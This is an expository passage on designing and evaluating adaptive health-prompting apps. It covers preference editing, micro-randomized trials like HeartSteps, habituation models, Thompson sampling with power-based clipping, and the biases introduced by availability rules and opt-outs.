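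A sample this small can suggest design ideas but can't show how common these wishes are. If only half of all users wanted sliders, three people chosen at random would all want them one time in eight. These three had chosen to come back, so they probably liked the software more than most people would. The deployment had no version that asked everyone the same way, so it can't show that adapting helped. Once the software began using the profiles, they affected which prompts people saw, and this may have made the profiles look more stable.

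### Correcting, dating and deleting a preference

Wang and colleagues also want users to be able to edit and delete stored preferences, but users may find it hard to judge a bare entry such as "prefers to work late". So the system should show when it made the entry, whether the user said it or the system inferred it, and the evidence for it. Coco's memory already links general statements about a user to the dated observations behind them. If the user could open those links, she might see that the entry is based only on observations from one week before a deadline.

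A system can also use dates to let entries expire. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, each adjustment weakens over time, so the assistant returns to its general behaviour unless new feedback renews it. This keeps a preference the user has forgotten about from affecting her indefinitely, and the system doesn't have to ask her another question. Letting a food allergy fade this way would be dangerous, so the rate should depend on the kind of information.

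How easily a user can delete a preference depends on where the system stores it. One version of Coco learns by revising a written list of instructions, and another by training additional model weights. A user could read an instruction and remove it, but she couldn't find a single preference among the weights. A deleted preference may also return if the system keeps the evidence and infers it again. The system should therefore record that she rejected it, much as Wang and colleagues' agent records which questions a user has refused to answer.

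Users also need control over the data collected about them. BITE asks before sharing browsing history from the period between two ratings and lets people pause data collection or exclude websites. Three of its eight users wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages.

When a user corrects an entry, the system should ask whether the entry was never true or has stopped being true. If it was never true, the system should discard it and anything inferred from it. If it has stopped being true, the system could, with the user's permission, keep the old entry with an end date to help estimate how long her preferences last and when to ask again.

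## Testing prompts when past prompts change the response

An app that always acts on its best guess soon stops collecting evidence about the alternative. Suppose the walking app predicts that suggestions will work on weekday evenings and sends one every weekday evening from then on. If its user forms a habit and would now walk without a suggestion, her log won't show it, because it contains no recent weekday evenings without one. After a rainy fortnight, the app may also predict that lunchtime suggestions will fail. If it then stops sending them, it will collect no evidence about whether they work in drier weather.

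The user's silence is hard to interpret as well. She may have seen the suggestion and decided against it, left her phone in another room, or stopped noticing notifications. The app should respond with a different suggestion, the same suggestion later, or a week without notifications, respectively. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a missing response can reflect disengagement rather than a neutral outcome.

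### Leaving each prompt partly to chance

A micro-randomized trial randomizes whether the system sends a prompt at each of many moments for each participant. A conventional trial usually randomizes each person once. Walton, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain the method using the first HeartSteps trial.

The team first chose five decision points, the moments when a suggestion might help. They had considered one every minute, but earlier data showed that employed people's step counts varied most around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner. Each participant set the exact times. At each decision point, the software sent nothing if the participant was unavailable, meaning that she seemed to be driving, was already walking, or had switched suggestions off, which she could do for one, two, four or eight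 hours. If she was available, it sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. The near-term outcome was her step count over the next 30 minutes, measured by a wristband.

Over six weeks, each participant had 210 decision points and was available at about 80% of them, which gave roughly 168 randomizations per person. About 101 of these resulted in a suggestion and 67 in no suggestion. Because suggestions were assigned at random, the moments with and without them should have been alike on average in weather, mood and everything else.

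If the probability of sending a suggestion is constant, analysts can estimate the suggestion's effect as the difference between the average step counts with and without it. If the probability varies, they divide each step count by the probability of the choice made at that moment, to prompt or not. If the chance of no suggestion was 0.2, an unprompted moment counts five times. If it was 0.02, the moment counts fifty times, so one unusual step count can dominate the estimate.

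The answer also depends on how often the trial prompts people. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) calls the quantity a causal excursion effect, because it compares brief departures from the trial's own schedule and averages over the prompts that people have already received. A model from Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, shows why this matters. Suppose that a suggestion on its own adds 60 steps to some later total, but that any two in a row interfere and lose 30. If the app prompts at each neighbouring moment with probability p, one more suggestion adds on average

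60 − 30p − 30p = 60 − 60p steps.

A trial with p = 0.2 would measure an effect of 48 steps and a trial with p = 0.6 would measure 24, and both results would be correct. If a designer saw the first result and decided to send suggestions at every opportunity, each additional suggestion would add no steps.

Analysts can also group the moments by what came before them. In this example, with p = 0.6, a suggestion adds 42 steps after a silent moment but only 12 after another suggestion.

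### Steps today and habits next month

More steps in the next half hour may not lead to a lasting habit. Qian used data from 37 people in the first HeartSteps trial to test whether suggestions in the first five weeks raised average daily steps in the sixth week. The estimated effect of one suggestion was 69 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −107 to 245, so Qian detected no lasting effect.

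The effect of a suggestion may have depended on when it was sent. Qian estimated that a suggestion at the very first decision point added 344 steps a day in week six (−74 to 761), and that the effect fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). At that rate, the effect reaches zero after about three weeks. In a more flexible model, it peaked at the end of the first week and reached zero around the end of the second. Qian concludes that early suggestions may do more to form habits. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is weak because both intervals include zero. It would also be surprising if a single notification added hundreds of steps a day five weeks later.

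If the decline is real, it may be because some participants formed the habit and no longer needed suggestions, or because others stopped reading them. The app also kept sending suggestions in week six, so the analysis can't show what people would have done if the suggestions had stopped.

Qian's measure includes later losses that a near-term comparison leaves out. Suppose a suggestion adds 50 steps but makes the user 20 percentage points less likely to be available at the next decision point, when the app would send an available user an equally useful suggestion with probability 0.6. The lasting effect is 50 − 50 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 44 steps. A comparison of steps in the next half hour would give 50.

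Comparing whole policies is even harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a re-analysis of the same trial that estimated the long-run results of sending nothing, sending a suggestion whenever the person was available, and sending one only at home or work. The data were not sufficient to show that the location rule increased activity or that it did better than sending whenever the person was available.

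### Fatigue that builds up and wears off

Habituation is a decline in response to a prompt after repeated exposure, which may recover after a rest. Researchers often model it as a hidden state that moves a little with each decision:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = A x<sub>t</sub> + B a<sub>t</sub> + K,

where x is how receptive the person is, a<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the system sends a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, A sets how much of the state carries over, B is the effect of the prompt and K pulls the person back toward a rested level. Take A = 0.9, B = −0.05 and K = 0.1. A fully rested user has a receptiveness of 1, and one who gets a prompt at every decision point drifts toward 0.5. Ten prompts in a row bring the rested user down to 0.67, and ten moments of silence then bring her back up to 0.89.

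An app without such a state will wrongly attribute her weakening response to a loss of interest in walking. It may then stop the suggestions permanently, when a few days without them would have restored most of their effect.

### How HeartSteps allowed for the later cost of a prompt

The first HeartSteps trial used fixed probabilities, and its data strongly suggested that the effect of suggestions weakened over time. For the second version, which entered the field in 2019, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed an algorithm that learned separately for each participant and counted the later cost of prompting. It tracked a "dosage":

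new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision point.

With five decision points a day, a week of constant prompting raises the dosage from 0 to 16.7, and a week without prompts then lowers it to 2.8. Messages asking people to stand up after sitting for a long time also count toward the dosage, because they interrupt people too.

Each night the algorithm updated its estimate of how much a suggestion raised activity in the next half hour. It also used the dosage to estimate how much a suggestion would reduce later activity. It sent a suggestion with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that the immediate gain exceeded the later loss. Suppose the estimated gain is 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the later loss is zero, the app should send the suggestion with probability 0.98. A loss of 0.08 lowers this to 0.66,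 and a loss of 0.16 lowers it to 0.12.

The team also limited the probability to between 0.1 and 0.8 so that the algorithm would keep learning and researchers could analyse the data afterwards. In the first case above, the app would therefore have used 0.80 instead of 0.98.

In simulations based on the first trial, the algorithm earned more reward for 29 of 37 participants than a standard one based only on immediate gains. The new algorithm allowed for later costs, but it was also built to handle a wrong model of unprompted activity. Early field data showed two weaknesses. One pilot participant's responsiveness began to fall around 10 July, but the app didn't start reducing the probability of a suggestion until about 16 July. Another participant showed no sign of benefiting, yet the probability still ranged between 0.2 and 0.4. Liao and colleagues judged this probably too high and began revising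 the algorithm.

Four versions of HeartSteps have run since 2015, and each trial after the first refined the algorithm or the protocol, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*. But Gazi and colleagues note that the participants, technology and content also changed, so comparing results across versions can't show whether the algorithm improved. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes two later systems that also learned during their trials. Oralytics prompts people to brush their teeth, and MiWaves sends messages about cannabis use. Both systems decide twice a day whether to send a message, based partly on recent engagement.

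HeartSteps has partly returned to fixed probabilities. In the ADAPT trial, people in cardiac rehabilitation use the app for about three months, and twice a day it sends a walking suggestion with probability 0.5. Liu and colleagues use the data to build a simulator and to set the prior for the learning algorithm in the 36-week trial, so the algorithm can start with evidence from many moments without a prompt.

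### Learning while keeping a comparison

An algorithm that learns well for one person can leave too little evidence about people in general. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a model called ROGUE ("reducing or gaining unknown efficacy"). In this model, the reward from each option, such as sending no message or suggesting a walk, depends on a fixed quality that the algorithm must learn and a state that changes with use. The model assumes that designers know the rule for how the state changes but not its starting value.

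The algorithm chooses by Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible values for each option, which is wider when it has less information about that option. At each decision it draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. This means it sometimes picks options it has little information about, and so gathers more. After each result, it updates its estimate for the option it used and moves the states of all the options forward in time, so an unused prompt recovers in the model as it would in the person.

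This version picks whatever looks best now, given the fatigue that earlier prompts have caused, but doesn't subtract the fatigue that the next prompt will cause. HeartSteps used dosage to account for both kinds of fatigue.

Li and colleagues measure performance by regret, the expected reward lost compared with a chooser that knows the true values. They prove that total regret over T decisions grows no faster than T<sup>3/4</sup>, apart from a logarithmic factor. Average regret per decision therefore shrinks roughly as 1/T<sup>1/4</sup>, and halving it can take 16 times as many decisions. At five decisions a day, 100 decisions take 20 days and 1,600 take 320 days. The bound is a worst case, so learning may be faster in practice.

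As learning proceeds, Thompson sampling can come to use one option almost all the time. Li and colleagues prevent this by "clipping", which means moving any probability that is too close to 0 or 1 back to a limit. They set the limit by statistical power, the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if it exists. In simplified form, the minimum probability for each option is

p<sub>min</sub> = (1/T) × [(1 + |A|) / |1 − |A|| + 2σ²z² / (NΔ²)],

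where A is the carry-over in the person's state, σ is the noise in the outcome, N is the number of participants, Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting and z depends on the error rates the researchers accept. With two options, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, z is about 2.49. If A = 0.9, σ = 1, Δ = 0.4, N = 15 and T = 210, the minimum is 0.115, so the app may prompt with a probability of at most 0.885.

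Li and colleagues write that the loss from clipping vanishes as a trial gains participants or runs longer. Their formula supports the claim about length better than the claim about participants. Doubling the length of the trial halves the minimum, but doubling the number of participants in this example lowers it only from 0.115 to 0.103, because the first term in the brackets, which covers uncertainty about each person's starting state, doesn't depend on N.

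The paper tests the method in simulations fitted to two data sets. One came from a micro-randomized trial in which office workers received either no message, a prompt to stand or a prompt to move each half hour. The reward was the reduction in sitting time. Over 1,000 simulated decisions, the new algorithm did better than two algorithms that don't model habituation. The paper reports an advantage of nearly one minute of standing per half hour over the next best algorithm, but it also says the new algorithm's regret was still approaching that of an earlier ROGUE method at the end. The evidence is therefore clearer for modelling habituation than for this particular way of choosing prompts.

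The other data came from 43 people with bipolar disorder who recorded their moods twice a day for six weeks. The simulation treated three types of therapeutic message as the options and a fall in depression scores as the reward. Over 600 decisions, averaged across 26 patients, both ROGUE methods again had higher reward and lower regret than the two algorithms that do not model habituation.

Li and colleagues tested power on the office data but not on the bipolar data, although the paper's abstract could suggest that both datasets supported the result. With 210 decisions per person and a target of 80% power, the clipped algorithms met the target with less regret than choosing at random. The unclipped algorithms had low regret but missed the target. In a separate test on invented data, with 15 participants and 90 decisions per participant, the clipped algorithms had power above 0.9 and an average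 regret of about 0.95 per decision. Choosing at random gave slightly more power but considerably more regret.

Both fitted simulations generated users from the same kind of model that the ROGUE algorithms assume, which favours those algorithms. Real people may recover at a different rate after a stressful week, or not at all.

### Two quiet moments or twenty

Suppose that the walking app makes 100 decisions over 20 days and that her step count in the half hour after a decision has a standard deviation of 300. The table shows how precisely the app could estimate the average effect of a suggestion, ignoring habituation.

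| Probability of a suggestion | Prompted moments | Unprompted moments | Standard error, one user | Standard error, 36 similar users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98 | 2 | 214 steps | 36 steps |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 75 steps | 12.5 steps |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 60 steps | 10 steps |

Lowering the probability of a suggestion from 0.98 to 0.80 removes about two-thirds of the error. Lowering it further to 0.50 removes only a fifth of the remaining error and results in another 30 fewer suggestions. At 0.98, there is also a 13% chance that all 100 decisions produce a suggestion, which leaves no decisions without one for comparison.

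The test withholds 18 suggestions that the app would otherwise have sent. If each would have added 50 steps, after allowing for later fatigue, she would walk 900 fewer steps over the 20 days, or 45 fewer a day. That seems acceptable for walking, but withholding reminders would not be acceptable for Luke's heart medicine, where a missed reminder may mean a missed dose. Li and colleagues suggest exploring less where the risk is higher.

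This burden falls on participants, while much of the benefit goes to researchers and future users. It is heaviest for people whose response the system can already predict well. Someone who reliably benefits misses useful suggestions because of the upper limit, and someone who never benefits keeps getting useless ones because of the lower limit. With a minimum probability of 0.1, the second person gets about ten unhelpful interruptions in every 100 decisions. Participants do get something back, since the moments without prompts give them a rest and let the app detect whether they no longer need it.

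A permanent cap also leaves her somewhat worse off for as long as she uses the app. Li and colleagues avoid this in a trial by letting the minimum shrink as the trial's planned length grows, and suggest that future algorithms could relax it once the estimates are precise enough. That makes sense if the effect is fixed. If her response keeps changing, an app that stops randomizing will again rely on old evidence, so it should keep randomizing a little.

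Scattered unprompted moments also can't show how she behaves when fully rested from prompts. If the app prompts her with probability 0.80 at each decision, the chance that any given ten consecutive decisions all pass without a prompt is about one in ten million. The 20 unprompted moments show what happens when the app skips one suggestion in a busy schedule. Testing whether she would do better with far fewer suggestions requires longer breaks.

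### Protections and the biases they bring

People should agree to the randomization itself, after being told that the app will sometimes withhold a suggestion predicted to help and sometimes send one predicted to be useless. Those who agree may tolerate interruptions better than most people, so the trial may underestimate the burden on everyone else. Knowing about the randomization could also change how they respond, for instance if they take a suggestion less seriously because it may have been sent at random. Dropout can cause a similar bias. The re-analysis of the first HeartSteps trial began with 44 people and excluded four who dropped out early and three who had technical problems. If the four left because the app annoyed them, data from the remaining 37 would overstate how welcome it was.

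Rest periods keep prompts from piling up, but they also mean that past prompts affect which moments researchers can study. Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, examined the messages about sitting in the second and third versions of HeartSteps. The app treated people as unavailable for an hour after any notification, and also after they took 2,000 steps in two hours. A message that got someone walking could therefore remove the next moments from the analysis. Comparing only available moments would miss part of the message's effect, whereas Qian's approach includes the effect on later availability.

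When the number of prompts is limited, they need to be spread out over time. The HeartSteps team wanted an average of 1.5 of these messages a day, or 0.5 in each four-hour block. Sending messages until the limit was reached would have put most of them early and left the evenings untested, so the algorithm divided the remaining allowance by the estimated number of suitable moments left. With an allowance of 0.5 and an estimated 20 moments left, it would ideally send a message at each with probability 0.025. Across 82 participants, the average was 1.49 messages a day, though some people got clearly more or less than the target.

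Under such a limit, the probability at one moment depends on what happened earlier in the block. Analysts who ignore this may confuse the effect of a message with the effect of the time of day. The app should record the actual probability at every decision. Software errors can also change the probability. A time-zone conversion error pushed many probabilities down to the minimum of 0.005, and Meng and colleagues had to exclude 5.4% of the blocks. Zhao recommends reporting the probabilities, the availability rules and the limits on burden as part of the policy under test.

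Opting out is a result of prompting, so researchers should count it as an outcome. Suppose that after 100 suggestions, 40 people walk and ten others switch off notifications, while after 100 moments without a suggestion, 30 people walk and two others switch them off. Suggestions raise walking by ten percentage points and opt-outs by eight. If analysts discard the people who opted out, the walking rates become 40/90 and 30/98. Suggestions then appear to raise walking by almost 14 points, and the analysis leaves out the increase in opt-outs.

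Counting every pause as a refusal would also be wrong, since someone may silence her phone for a meeting. In the second and third HeartSteps trials, people could be unavailable because they had been active, had received a recent notification, had asked not to be disturbed, or had a watch that wasn't sending data. The database kept only one yes-or-no flag for all four reasons, so nobody could later tell whether a person had asked for quiet or was unavailable for another reason. An app should store each reason separately where it can, and it could offer an optional one-tap answer such as "busy" or "too many". People who are tired of the app will be the least likely to tap it, so the answers will probably understate fatigue.

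A sustained period without prompts can show how people behave when recent prompts aren't affecting them, which scattered unprompted moments can't. In the second and third HeartSteps trials, participants were meant to wear the tracker for a week before the app sent anything. In the pilot of the second version, the first eight people took 125 more steps on average in the half hour after each decision time than they had during this initial period. But the unprompted period always came first, so better weather or growing familiarity with the tracker could explain some of the rise. The period also lasted longer than planned for many people, with a median of 11 days in the two trials, because some didn't wear the tracker every day.

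Randomizing the timing of later quiet weeks would keep the weather from biasing the comparison, but the effects of earlier prompts would still carry over. By the HeartSteps formula, about a sixth of the dosage remains after seven days of rest, so analysts should examine the first days of a break separately. Someone who has come to rely on suggestions may also walk less after they stop than if she had never received them, which would make the app look more useful than it is. Longer breaks would help show whether her walking recovers.
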